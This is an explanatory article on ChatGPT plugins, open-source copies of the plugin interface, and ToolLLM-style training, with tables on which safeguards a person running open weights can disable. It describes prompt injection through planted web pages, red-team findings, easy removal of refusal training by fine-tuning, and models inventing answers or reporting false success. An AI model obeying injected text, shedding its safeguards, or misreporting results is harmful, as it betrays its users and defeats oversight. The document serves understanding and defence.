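# Open-source versions of ChatGPT plugins, and the safety of giving open-weight models external tools

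## ChatGPT plugins: how a chat model uses tools, and who runs the safeguards

ChatGPT plugins were outside services that OpenAI's chat model could call during a conversation. OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023, with plugins from twelve companies. The model could use the travel site Kayak to answer questions about flights, for example, or Wolfram to do calculations. OpenAI ran two more plugins itself, a web browser and a Python interpreter. It also published the code for another plugin, which developers could host themselves, for searching a person's or company's own documents.

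Plugins address a limitation that OpenAI described in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023): a language model learns only from its training data and can produce only text. The text may contain useful instructions, but another program has to carry them out. That program is ordinary software, which anyone who has a model can write. Within days, open-source developers were writing such programs for models they could download and run on their own computers. Since then, people have asked whether these models can use tools as well as closed ones do, and which protections remain when no company runs the software between the model and the tools.

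### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a relatively small program that combines them with the input text to compute an output. Training sets the weights, which hold nearly everything distinctive about a model, including its knowledge and its tendency to decline certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can freely download.

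OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights on its own servers, so every request passed through machines where the company could filter it, log it or block the account that sent it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement for closed models, in which the deployer controls the interface everyone uses to reach the model. Open-weight models generally have no such central point of control. Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline, copy it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

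Release is also permanent, because nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model once its weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from the first International AI Safety Report that makes this point. The passage also gives the case for release, which is that researchers around the world get direct access to a model most of them could never afford to build, and can use it to advance the technology and to find and fix its flaws.

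Many companies host open-weight models behind their own interfaces, where they can run the same filters and account checks as OpenAI. But a user who dislikes a host's rules can take the weights and run the model elsewhere, which was impossible with the models behind ChatGPT in 2023.

### One request, step by step

A plugin consisted of a web service and two text files describing it. The first, a short manifest, gave the plugin's name, described what it did and pointed to the second, an interface specification. The specification listed the service's operations and the data each one needed. It was written in OpenAPI (no relation to OpenAI), a format web developers had already used for about ten years.

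OpenAI's example plugin was a to-do list. The manifest in its announcement has ten entries, including a name and description for people, a separate name and description for the model, the address of the specification, and a login type, set to "none". *ChatGPT Plugin Examples*, by the developer breadchris (2023), reproduces a fuller version from OpenAI's documentation, with the specification and the server's code. This version defines three operations: getTodos returns a user's list, addTodo adds an item, and deleteTodo removes one.

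When a user has enabled this plugin, ChatGPT first requests the manifest and then the specification, as a server log in the OpenAI forum thread *cURL commands to test TODO plugin server independent of ChatGPT*, dated May 2023, shows. According to OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quotes in another thread, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, OpenAI's platform then puts a compact description of the plugin, with its operations and some examples, into a message that goes to the model and that the user never sees. The model is not retrained. It relies only on the description in its context, meaning the text it works from when it produces the next reply.

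The user now asks ChatGPT to put "Send flowers" on the list. According to the specification, a model that does not know the username should ask for it before making any queries, so ChatGPT asks, and the user answers "john". The model then produces a tool call, which does not yet change the list. The call is structured text that contains the operation (addTodo), the username and the content, `{"todo": "Send flowers"}`.

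The program around the model, which developers call a harness, then reads the call and sends a request over the internet to the to-do server. For ChatGPT, the harness was OpenAI's platform. The server looks up the list stored under "john", creates one if none exists, appends the item and returns "OK". The harness adds this reply to the model's context, and the model writes the sentence that the user reads. If the task needs another call, these steps repeat. A model that a harness runs through many such rounds towards a goal is called an agent.

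Even this small example can go wrong without an attacker. To delete an item, the model must give its position in the list. The server counts from zero, but this is not in the specification. If the position does not exist, the server deletes nothing and still returns "OK"; a comment in the code reads "fail silently, it's a simple plugin". A model that counted from one would delete the wrong item or nothing, and could report success in either case because the server returned "OK".

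Willison (2023), in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, describes a more serious version of this from the day after the launch. Willison, a software developer, had connected ChatGPT to a database about Datasette, his open-source project for publishing data. When asked for the most popular Datasette plugins, the model wrote a correct database query, the server returned five names with their scores, and ChatGPT turned them into readable prose. But in a couple of other cases, it invented answers after looking up the real ones. Willison guessed that the platform cut long results short and the model made up the missing part. Whatever the cause, a tool call gives a model access to the right answer but does not guarantee that the model will use it.

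The instructions in this arrangement are in plain English, which matters for what came after. Willison's guide for the model was a paragraph of tips on which database commands to use. Wolfram's was longer and told the model to break a problem into steps before sending anything. Anderson (2023), an investor writing two weeks after the launch, called this a kind of programming in *Peeking under the hood with ChatGPT plugins*. Such instructions are quick to write but imprecise, since a model may read a description more broadly or more narrowly than its author intended.

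The other is that OpenAI stood between users and plugins. In *LLM Platform Security*, a study of the plugin system, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) note that users and plugins rarely interacted directly, apart from steps such as logging in to the plugin's service. OpenAI reviewed the plugins, showed them to the model, made the calls and passed back the results, so it could put a safeguard at every stage of the loop.

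### What the red team found, and how OpenAI responded

Before the launch, OpenAI asked a red team, people who attack a system so that its makers can fix it, to test plugins with no safeguards in place. The team found ways for plugins to carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information the model had sent them.

Prompt injection follows from the loop itself. The user's request, the plugin's description and any web page a tool fetches all reach the model as text in the same context, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts carry the user's authority. Someone who controls a web page can therefore hide instructions in it, and the model may follow them against the user's interests. The idea was older than plugins. On 1 March 2023 Willison (2023) linked to a demonstration in which a planted web page made Microsoft's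 Bing Chat try to trick its user into revealing personal information. Willison wrote that letting chatbots take in arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble". Later that year Willison (2023) reported the first working demonstration he had seen in which such an attack on ChatGPT plugins exposed private data.

OpenAI put its strongest protections into the tools it ran itself. It restricted the browser to GET requests, which fetch pages. The browser could not send POST requests, which are normally needed to submit a form or place an order. OpenAI wrote that this restriction reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. For example, a page that the browser only reads can still contain planted instructions. The browser searched through Microsoft's Bing, whose "safe mode" screens out some harmful material, and it ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's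 systems. It also showed the sites it had visited and cited them in its answers so that users could check them.

The code interpreter needed a different kind of limit, since a program can do almost anything its computer allows. OpenAI ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed environment with temporary storage and a cap on resources, and blocked it from reaching the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the interpreter less useful but called it the right trade-off to start with. The document-search plugin had no outside effects, so the main danger was that a developer would load files users had no right to see.

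OpenAI first gave plugin access to a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list, then to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers in May 2023. At most 15 developers could use a plugin that OpenAI had not yet reviewed, and one developer complained about this limit in the forum thread *Install Unverified Plugin*.

Plugins from other companies ran on those companies' servers, where OpenAI could not sandbox them, and many existed to do things that the browser could not. For these plugins, OpenAI relied mostly on rules. According to Iqbal and colleagues, it required encrypted connections, a login for any plugin that acted on a user's behalf, and a confirmation step for requests that might change a user's data. It let each plugin communicate only with its own web domain, and the user identifiers it passed along expired within a day. It also said it would remove any plugin that changed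 after review, a sensible rule because the developer could alter the service at any time.

Iqbal and colleagues considered these safeguards a step in the right direction, but not enough. They collected the manifests of 268 plugins on 6 June 2023, read them alongside the specifications, and tested those that looked suspicious in ChatGPT. They found numerous plugins with the potential for the attacks on their list. They aimed only to show that potential, and cautioned that a risky plugin may come from a bug or careless design as easily as from malice. They also judged the plugin review "frail", which limits how well rules for developers can protect users. This criticism rests on thinner evidence, namely online anecdotes and some developers' experience.

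### Who operates each safeguard

The table below covers the protections around ChatGPT and its plugins, and those that hosts of chat models commonly use. The last column is about someone running a downloaded open-weight model on private hardware, with a harness they chose.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | Can a person running the weights privately switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests | The developer, before release; the result is part of the weights | Yes, by altering the model, which takes some skill |
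| Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers | The host | Yes, by not running them |
| Account monitoring and bans | The host | Yes; there is no account, and nobody else sees the requests |
| Plugin review | The company that runs the plugin store | Yes; a private harness can load plugins that nobody has reviewed |
| Limits on the tool, such as GET-only browsing or a sandbox | Whoever runs the tool | Yes for tools on the person's own machine, no for tools on someone else's |
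| User confirmation before an action | The harness, or the plugin's developer | Yes if the harness asks, no if the outside service does |
| The outside service's own login and rules | The outside service | No |
| Patching and withdrawal | The developer and the host | Yes; an old copy keeps working unchanged |

Of these safeguards, only refusal training comes with the model, and a good deal of research shows that it is easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards of this kind are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. A 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, may partly explain why refusal training is so easy to remove. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top. If refusal is such a wrapper, removing it leaves the underlying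 knowledge in place. Developers have tried to build models that resist this, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo their techniques. Users can also get models that others have already modified. *Open Technical Problems* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open model for customer service may therefore end up with weaker safeguards than the model had when it was downloaded.

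A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems* considers such tools very valuable, but also trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Both are true because they concern different users, and the same goes for much of the table. The confirmation step, for example, protects a user when the model has misunderstood a request or been misled by a planted web page. Someone who runs an open model at home wants that protection as much as a ChatGPT subscriber does, and has every reason to leave it on. But a user who intends harm will simply approve each action. Sandboxes work in much the same way. The ability to switch a safeguard off therefore matters a great deal for deliberate misuse, but rather less for accidents and prompt injection, where the user wants the safeguard to work.

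It is uncertain how many people would want to switch off the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so, but raises concerns about the highly motivated few. The host's protections are absent for those users.

The outside service can also run safeguards. A bank, a shop or an email provider can require a login, limit the number of requests and close an account, whatever model is sending the requests. Some plugins could also restrict access to ChatGPT alone. OpenAI published the range of IP addresses its servers used, so a plugin could accept traffic only from those addresses. In another version of the to-do example, the server and OpenAI share a secret token. The version without a login has none of these protections, so its server answers any well-formed request and returns John's list to anyone who gives the name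 "john".

This mattered for the open-source copies because OpenAI had made the interface easy to reuse. Each manifest was at a standard public address on the plugin's website, under the neutral name "ai-plugin.json". Anderson found half of the launch partners' manifests on the first guess and expected open models such as LLaMA to support the format soon. Open projects including BMTools and Open Assistant did adopt it. LAION's *Plugins Technical Details*, which documents Open Assistant's plugin support, lists support only for GET requests to plugins that need no login. A login requirement was therefore a real barrier for an early open harness, though it is a weaker one when a person has an account with the service and lets the model use it.

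Hosting makes the most visible difference in patching. In December 2023, Willison (2023) called OpenAI's fix for a known way to leak data out of ChatGPT half-baked, since the iPhone app still lacked it and a clever attacker could probably get around it. But OpenAI could add the fix to its own service, and improve it later, without asking users to install anything. The maker of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers should set the margin of safety differently for open-weight models. A protection that the host would normally add later has to be in place before release, or the developer has to do without it.

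### Withdrawal and successors

The original plugins lasted about a year. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to a post on its forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, which repeats the dates from the official notice. OpenAI cited the popularity of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that it had introduced in November 2023. The new GPT Store had hundreds of thousands of GPTs, while the plugin store had just over 1,000 plugins. OpenAI did not list safety among its reasons. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier told an interviewer that plugins "don't have product market fit". Similarly, in June 2023 Willison was using the browser and the code interpreter every day, but he had not kept using any of the plugins from other companies.

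ChatGPT continued to use outside services after the original plugins ended. GPTs could call them through "actions", which Iqbal and colleagues describe as similar in structure to plugins. Apps came next, and OpenAI opened its app directory to submissions in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). A Plugin Directory replaced the app directory on 9 July 2026, according to the release notes in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected business customers on the Enterprise plan and directs creators to the new plugins.

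Plugins are packaged differently in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a plugin can contain skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts, and a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to services. The controls are also finer. Timms (2026), whose company sells such integrations and has an interest in the comparison, recalls in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that the old plugins had broad access once installed. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that installing a plugin now gives it no access beyond what the connected account allows, that some actions need approval, and that a company's administrators can disable a plugin for their staff.

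OpenAI's review rules show how much it has come to worry about the text that a model reads. The *Plugin guidelines* require developers to verify their identity, and forbid descriptions written to override the platform's instructions, conceal what a tool does or steer the model away from a competitor's plugin. Developers must also label every tool on a plugin's server to show whether it only reads data, whether it could destroy something and whether it reaches the open internet. The guidelines add that these labels inform the safeguards in the client, meaning ChatGPT or whatever other program runs the tools, but do not replace a login or a human's confirmation. A harness on a private computer can read the same labels, but its owner decides whether it acts on them.

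## Open Assistant and BMTools: copying the plugin interface in 2023

Open-source developers could try to replace two parts of ChatGPT's plugin system: the harness, which fetched plugin descriptions and made the calls, and the model, which chose what to call. The harness was much easier to replace because OpenAI had published the manifest format, and a programmer could write a reader for it within weeks. A good chat model required large amounts of training data and computing power. Some projects therefore released only the harness as open source and sent the user's requests to a closed model over the internet.

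Open Assistant, a volunteer project organised by the German non-profit LAION, set out to open both the model and the harness. BMTools, from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, and OpenAgents, from researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere, were open harnesses that relied, at least at first, on closed models. Anyone can inspect an open harness and change how the model reaches its tools. But if the model is closed, the company that runs it still receives every request and can refuse it.

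### How Open Assistant used a plugin

The volunteers who built Open Assistant wanted it to do more than chat. The project's README, LAION's *Open Assistant*, describes an assistant that could "use APIs" (the interfaces through which programs call a service), look up information and run on consumer hardware. The volunteers released their first models on 15 April 2023. According to Stanley (2023), one of the developers, the models were trained on more than 50,000 instructions and responses that volunteers had contributed.

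One of these models was based on Pythia and had 12 billion parameters, and its licence allowed any use, including commercial use. The better-known model, which ran on the public chat site, was based on Meta's LLaMA and had 30 billion parameters. Meta allowed only research use of LLaMA, so the team published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, and users needed a copy of the original weights to rebuild the model. Stanley listed integrations "similar to the plugins proposed for ChatGPT" as future work.

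On 2 May 2023, Open Assistant added a basic plugin system written by a first-time contributor with the username draganjovanovich. The contributor described it as a proof of concept and included a small calculator plugin as an example for other developers (Open Assistant, 2023).

To add a plugin, a user pasted the address of its manifest into the chat site. In the code, the list of enabled plugins was one of the settings sent with each request, along with the maximum reply length. Software in front of the model, which LAION calls middleware, checked whether the user had enabled a plugin. If so, it read the manifest and the interface specification and wrote a prompt for the model describing the plugin's operations.

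Before replying to the user, the model went through what LAION calls an "inner monologue", a series of extra exchanges in which the middleware prompted the model for the next step, called the service and collected the result. The middleware then put this material into a final prompt, and the model wrote its reply to the user. The model could also answer directly, without using the plugin.

According to the project's change log, LAION's *Releases*, the harness initially used the first tool that scored above 75% for similarity, presumably between the tool's name and the name the model had written. A later fix made it choose the tool with the highest score. A harness needs approximate matching only if the model sometimes gets names wrong. Other updates added reporting of intermediate steps and let server operators limit the "depth" of plugin use, probably meaning the number of steps in a row.

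### Which limits came from the model

Open Assistant could send only GET requests, and only to plugins that needed no login. The login limit came from the software. The model's abilities hardly matter here, because a harness can attach a key to a request after the model has written it. Other open harnesses did this with the same manifests. For example, LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, has a loader for ChatGPT plugins, with instructions for adding authorization to the requests. LAION's documentation gives no reason for leaving logins out, though a volunteer-run site had good cause to avoid holding users' passwords.

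LAION traced much of the GET limit to the model rather than the software. A GET request usually needs only a few values in a web address, while other requests often carry structured data that the model has to fill in correctly. LAION thought the best solution was to show the model the complete specification instead of explaining each interface in prompts. That required a larger context and more capable models, which were "still in development". In the meantime, the middleware truncated specifications and added or removed parts of the prompt at each step. A model is unlikely to call an operation correctly if the middleware has cut that operation's description.

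Results also varied a lot between models and between plugins. LAION named two properties of the model, context size and the ability to follow instructions, as among the biggest limitations. Prompt wording and formatting also mattered. The original contributor warned that a single line break or quotation mark in certain places could affect how well the model used a plugin, and LAION suggested rewriting the tool descriptions for some models. When an open model failed at a task, a user could not easily tell whether the model or the prompt was at fault.

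Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, dealt with this a year later by restricting the choice of model. The tools it added to its chat service in June 2024 worked only with Command R+, whose weights Cohere had published. A member of the team, victor (2024), in *[FEATURE] Tools*, explained that this model was optimised for using tools and had performed well in tests. Many of Open Assistant's difficulties thus came from using a general chat model that nobody had specifically trained to use tools.

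### The web retriever, and the end of the project

LAION's *Plugins List* has two official plugins. One was meant to compliment the user at all times. The other, the web retriever, fetched a web page or PDF so that the model could summarise small parts of it. Users could supply an address or just ask a question. The retriever worked with static pages, so it suited Wikipedia better than sites whose text appears only after a browser runs scripts.

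The web retriever did a similar job to OpenAI's browser and was vulnerable to prompt injection in the same way, a risk LAION's plugin documentation does not discuss. The limit to GET requests incidentally gave some of the protection that OpenAI had deliberately built into its browser, but a GET request can still leak private information from a conversation through the URL it requests.

Community plugins show how much a plugin could change the assistant's behaviour. One made it answer with lots of emojis. Another was named after Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat, and its description was "I have been a good Sydney." These were jokes, but an attacker could have used a plugin to supply misleading text in the same way.

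Open Assistant's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the project's shutdown in a video of 24 October 2023, which Willison summarised in *OpenAssistant is Completed*. Kilcher considered the project a success because other teams had used its dataset to train their models, but running the infrastructure and the moderation teams took too much work to justify continuing.

That reason matters for safety as well as budgets, because the weights stayed public after the service and its moderation ended. The European Open Source AI Index lists a Pythia-based Open Assistant model as available on Hugging Face.

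### BMTools: Python functions as plugins

BMTools was in use by mid-April 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI announced plugins. The documentation, OpenBMB's *BMTools*, gives its aim as "the open-source academic version of ChatGPT-Plugins". Users could load an existing ChatGPT plugin by giving the address of a site such as the shopping service Klarna. They could also write a tool as ordinary Python functions, which BMTools made compatible with OpenAI's plugin interface and ran as a small web service on the user's computer. Many tools needed a key for an outside service, and users put these keys in a local file, which got around the login problem that Open Assistant had left unsolved.

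In BMTools, the model chose among these functions using their names and the comments describing them, though neither affects what a function does in ordinary Python. OpenBMB advised developers to make the two names attached to each function match. It also suggested returning error messages with instructions for the model on whether to retry or what to do next. Such messages would have helped with the to-do plugin in OpenAI's documentation, which returned "OK" even when it had deleted nothing.

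For tasks that needed several tools, BMTools used a hierarchy. The model at the top was given each tool as a single service that it could query in plain language. The tool then selected from its own operations and returned an answer. In one example, a model with access to a chemistry tool and Wolfram Alpha is asked how many benzene rings a chemical compound has and to plot and integrate a function. The hierarchy probably also saved context, because the model at the top did not need a description of every operation.

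That example has a space for an OpenAI API key, so a closed model did the reasoning. Later instructions from OpenBMB explain how to add CPM-Bee, the group's own open model, by copying its code into BMTools, which let users run both the model and BMTools locally. OpenBMB soon began training open models specifically to call tools, in the work that became ToolLLM. A later README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, refers anyone looking for new features to XAgent, another of the group's projects.

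### OpenAgents: 200 plugins and a closed model

OpenAgents came closest to copying ChatGPT as a finished product. *OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a website with three agents. One analyzed data, one used plugins and one controlled the user's own Chrome browser. The Plugins Agent had more than 200 plugins, which the team found through OpenAI's plugin store and RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. By the team's count in September 2023, BMTools had 32 tools and ChatGPT Plus at least 500.

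OpenAgents could choose plugins for its users, who in ChatGPT had to choose them before asking a question. It converted the request and each tool's description into numerical representations of their meaning and looked for close matches. The agent then sent a query to the chosen plugin. In a second prompt, a model received the plugin's specification and had to select an operation and fill in the values. If the call failed, the model received another prompt containing its earlier attempts and the errors. In a further prompt, a model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the result contained valid information. OpenAgents spread this work over several calls to a stronger model than Open Assistant's, which had to fit it into a short context.

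That model was GPT-4 or Claude, both closed. Xie and colleagues write that OpenAgents could "theoretically" run on any open model, but they do not report how well its plugins worked with one. Their experience suggests it would have been difficult. The instructions for an agent often ran to several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and weaker models sometimes produced output in the wrong format, which spoiled the display or stopped the response. They also saw significant improvement in the open models of the time. XLang, the lab behind the project, advertised it as able to do what ChatGPT Plus did "but with OPEN Code". The code was open, although the models it used were closed.

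### Safeguards in the documentation

The table below lists the model each project used and what its documentation covers. The projects may have made checks that they didn't document. Maintainers on GitHub, for example, normally review code before accepting it.

| Project | Model that did the reasoning | Who reviewed plugins | What the operator recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | Its own models, with varying degrees of openness | The project separated official from community plugins; it documented no review process | Responses and feedback on the public site; nothing documented about plugin calls |
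| BMTools | OpenAI's in the documented example; later also CPM-Bee | Contributors supplied a test and a readme; no safety review documented | Nothing documented |
| OpenAgents | GPT-4 and Claude | The team chose the plugins and tested whether models could use them; no safety criteria documented | Users' interactions with the agents, and their feedback |

Open Assistant used its records mainly to improve its models, and an update in May 2023 let users keep individual chats out of the training data. The project also planned to screen conversations with a safety system called blade2blade, but its plugin documentation does not specify whether any such screening covered text returned by plugins. The first version of the plugin menu displayed "verified" plugins differently, but the contributor who described it did not say who would verify them.

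BMTools had the loosest restrictions on running code. Its sample tool runs whatever Python code the model sends directly on the machine that hosts the tool, without a sandbox like the one around OpenAI's code interpreter. The sample is a teaching example of a few lines, and a developer could add a sandbox, but people often copy such examples unchanged.

OpenAgents took more precautions. It ran Python in an isolated container, and its Data Agent's prompt told the model to refuse malicious code, such as commands that delete files, reveal sensitive information or connect to the network. The Plugins Agent's prompt had no comparable rule, although the agent's plugins could reach outside services. The team relied partly on users to supervise the browser agent, since they could watch each step and interrupt it.

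Anyone who hosted one of these harnesses could change all of this. LAION names the files that contain Open Assistant's prompts because editing them could improve results. A user could delete the rule about malicious code in OpenAgents, but the requests would still go to OpenAI or Anthropic, where the model's refusal training and the company's account rules applied. Replacing GPT-4 with an open model would have removed the company's control over the account and much of the reliability that made the plugins useful in 2023.

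## ToolLLM: training open models to call thousands of services

During 2023 several research groups tried to give open models the training in tool use that Open Assistant's model had lacked. The largest effort came from OpenBMB, the group behind BMTools. Its paper *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported in July that a small open model, trained on more than 100,000 worked examples, could use thousands of web services about as well as ChatGPT. The models from that year are long obsolete, but the work showed how cheaply training could narrow the gap with closed models and how hard that gap was to measure.

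### What open models got wrong

Two months earlier, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) had examined how open models failed in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*. The team worked at SambaNova Systems, an AI company, and had a commercial reason to want open models to succeed, because businesses such as Samsung had begun barring staff from sending internal information to closed services.

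The researchers gave each model a plain-language request and the documentation for a tool's functions, then ran the calls the model wrote. In a simulated search for houses for sale, GPT-4 succeeded on 77% of requests, the open model StarCoder on 7%, and LLaMA and CodeGen on none.

Xu and colleagues sorted the failures into three types, using the example of a user who wants to send a robot to position (20, 30). A model might pick the wrong function and raise the robot's arm. It might pick the right function but fill in the values wrongly, sending the robot to (30, 20). Or it might surround the correct command with an explanation in English, so that a program cannot run the output. On questions to a weather service, LLaMA failed 61% of the time, most often because of wrong values. GPT-4 failed 19% of the time and never chose the wrong function. It often chose the right one even without documentation,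 so the team suspected that it had seen examples of such calls during training.

They tried a remedy for each type of failure:

- To teach the models which function to choose, they trained them on example calls. A developer wrote templates that paired a request with the right calls and left blanks for details such as the city or the price. A program then filled in the blanks at random, which turned 100 house-search templates into 1,800 training examples.
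- To help with the values, they added three worked examples to each prompt. A retriever, a program that searches a collection for relevant items, picked the examples most similar to the request.
- To stop the explanations, they wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, that told the model to produce only code.

Writing the templates and examples took a developer about one day per tool. The table shows the results on the team's eight tasks. GPT-4 received the same prompt and examples but no extra training, which OpenAI did not yet offer for it. Most scores are percentages of requests completed, but the VirtualHome score is the overlap with a correct solution, and the WebShop score is the reward from a simulated shop.

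| Task | Best open model, documentation only | Best open model, all three remedies | GPT-4, prompt and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 39 | 100 | 99 |
| Cat-picture service | 78 | 99 | 98 |
| House search | 7 | 87 | 98 |
| Trip booking | 13 | 86 | 99 |
| Google Sheets | 6 | 21 | 69 |
| VirtualHome (household chores) | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Tabletop (robot arm) | not tested | 16 | 84 |

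Xu and colleagues concluded that open models had become competitive with GPT-4 on four of the eight tasks: the weather service, the cat pictures, VirtualHome and WebShop. That count is generous, because GPT-4 was easy to match on VirtualHome, where it did badly, and on WebShop, where it scored zero, and the weather and cat-picture requests needed only one call each. The house search, though not among the four, is arguably better evidence that the remedies worked, because the gap there shrank from about 70 points to 11. Open models stayed far behind on requests that took some reasoning, such as working out which spreadsheet cell holds the price of beef.

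Training helped the most. Removing it from the full set of remedies lowered scores on five to seven of the eight tasks, depending on the model. Removing the examples lowered scores on three to five tasks, and removing the system prompt lowered them on at most three. On the house search, LLaMA reached 85% with training alone and 66% with examples alone.

The training could also make the model worse at some tools, which the headline results don't show. LLaMA scored 37% on Google Sheets and 34% on Tabletop with three examples in its prompt and no training, but 3% and 8% with all three remedies. The training set had only 118 examples for Google Sheets and 74 for Tabletop, so the model may have become worse at these two tools as it learned the easier ones.

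Training a model to follow general instructions was no substitute for training it on tool calls. Dolly, a chat model built on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, completed none of the weather requests, whereas plain Pythia completed 53%. Models trained on large amounts of code did unusually well for their size, which makes sense because a tool call is a small piece of code.

### Letting a closed model write the lessons

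A day's work per tool is manageable for a company with a dozen tools, but it adds up to years for a model meant to use thousands. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, found a way to produce examples with less work. They collected 1,645 API calls that load machine-learning models from three public libraries, wrote 18 examples by hand, and had GPT-4 write about ten realistic requests for each call.

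After training on these pairs, Gorilla, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, wrote the correct call for 59% to 84% of test requests, depending on the library. GPT-4 did so for 18% to 39%, and often named models that did not exist. The comparison favoured Gorilla because it had trained on calls from the same libraries, while GPT-4 had to answer from memory. The test also only compared the text of a single call with the right answer, without running the call.

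Qin and colleagues wanted to cover requests that take several calls to real services. They named their dataset ToolBench, a name Xu and colleagues had already used for their own set of eight tasks. The earlier ToolBench is a test on eight tools, while ToolLLM's is mainly a training set that covers 16,464 APIs and includes a test.

### One request through the ToolLLM pipeline

The 16,464 APIs came from RapidAPI, a marketplace that also supplied plugins for OpenAgents. A developer needs only one RapidAPI key to try its services, so the ToolLLM team largely avoided the login problem that had limited Open Assistant. The team downloaded the documentation of 53,190 APIs and discarded those that failed, responded slowly or returned useless output. The remaining APIs belonged to 3,451 tools, since one tool often has several APIs.

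ChatGPT then wrote nearly 200,000 requests. For each batch, the team gave it the documentation for a few APIs and three examples written by human experts, then asked for ten requests that would need those APIs and a list of the APIs each request used. Tools picked at random rarely fit into one sensible request, so the team drew two to five at a time from the same RapidAPI category or collection.

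The team's prompt includes a sample request of the kind they wanted. The user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, presumably the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and throw a party for it. The user asks for cat facts and NBA news as inspiration, and for a hotel near downtown Houston. Each of these three needs a different tool.

ChatGPT then had to carry out each request by calling the real services. At every step it wrote a short thought, the name of an API and the values to send, and received the service's reply. It ended each attempt by calling a function named "Finish", either to give its answer or to give up and start again. The paper doesn't include a solution to the cat request, but a plausible one would fetch cat facts and the latest NBA news, look up downtown Houston in the hotel service, and then ask for a list of hotels there.

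If that last call failed, a model using ReACT, a common method at the time, could keep repeating the mistake because it followed a single line of thoughts and actions. ToolLLM arranged the attempts as a tree. If ChatGPT gave up, the program went back to an earlier step, perhaps the one just after the NBA news arrived, showed ChatGPT what it had already tried from there, and told it to do something different. The search followed each branch to its end before starting another, and stopped at the first success to limit calls to OpenAI.

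In a preliminary test, ChatGPT completed 64% of requests with the tree search and 35% with ReACT. Repeating ReACT until it had used the same budget as the tree search raised its rate to only 45%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the tree search's advantage.

Going back a step is harmless as long as the calls only look things up. But if a call books a hotel room, the booking remains after the model abandons that branch. Xu and colleagues had scored only each model's first answer because a program in real use often gets one chance to act.

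The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, on the 126,486 requests that ChatGPT had solved. The trained model, ToolLLaMA, learned to reproduce ChatGPT's thoughts, calls and final answers. Because services often return long replies, the team doubled the length of text the model could handle and shortened any reply of more than 1,024 tokens.

A user who sends the cat request to the finished system will not know which of the 16,464 APIs the request needs, so a second, much smaller model suggests the five closest in meaning to it, much as OpenAgents chose plugins. This smaller model learned from ChatGPT's lists of which APIs went with which request. It scored 85 on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality, while a general-purpose model from OpenAI scored 45. ToolLLaMA did as well with the five suggestions as when the researchers gave it the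 APIs the request was based on.

### How close ToolLLaMA came to ChatGPT

Qin and colleagues evaluated models by pass rate and win rate. The pass rate is the share of requests that a model completes within a limited number of steps. The win rate is the share of requests on which a judge rates the model's solution above one that ChatGPT produced with ReACT. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means the two are level. ChatGPT was also the judge. It evaluated each solution at least four times, and the majority verdict counted. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 87% of the time on passes and 80% on wins.

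| Model | Pass rate with ReACT | Pass rate with tree search | Win rate with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 16.5 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
| Claude 2 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 43.5 |
| Vicuna and Alpaca, open chat models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the tree search, ToolLLaMA passed slightly more requests than its teacher, ChatGPT, although the judge rated its solutions slightly lower. With ReACT, it was well behind ChatGPT and GPT-4, so much of its near-parity came from the harness, which runs the search. The training was still essential, because Vicuna and Alpaca, which other groups had made from LLaMA, passed no requests even with the search.

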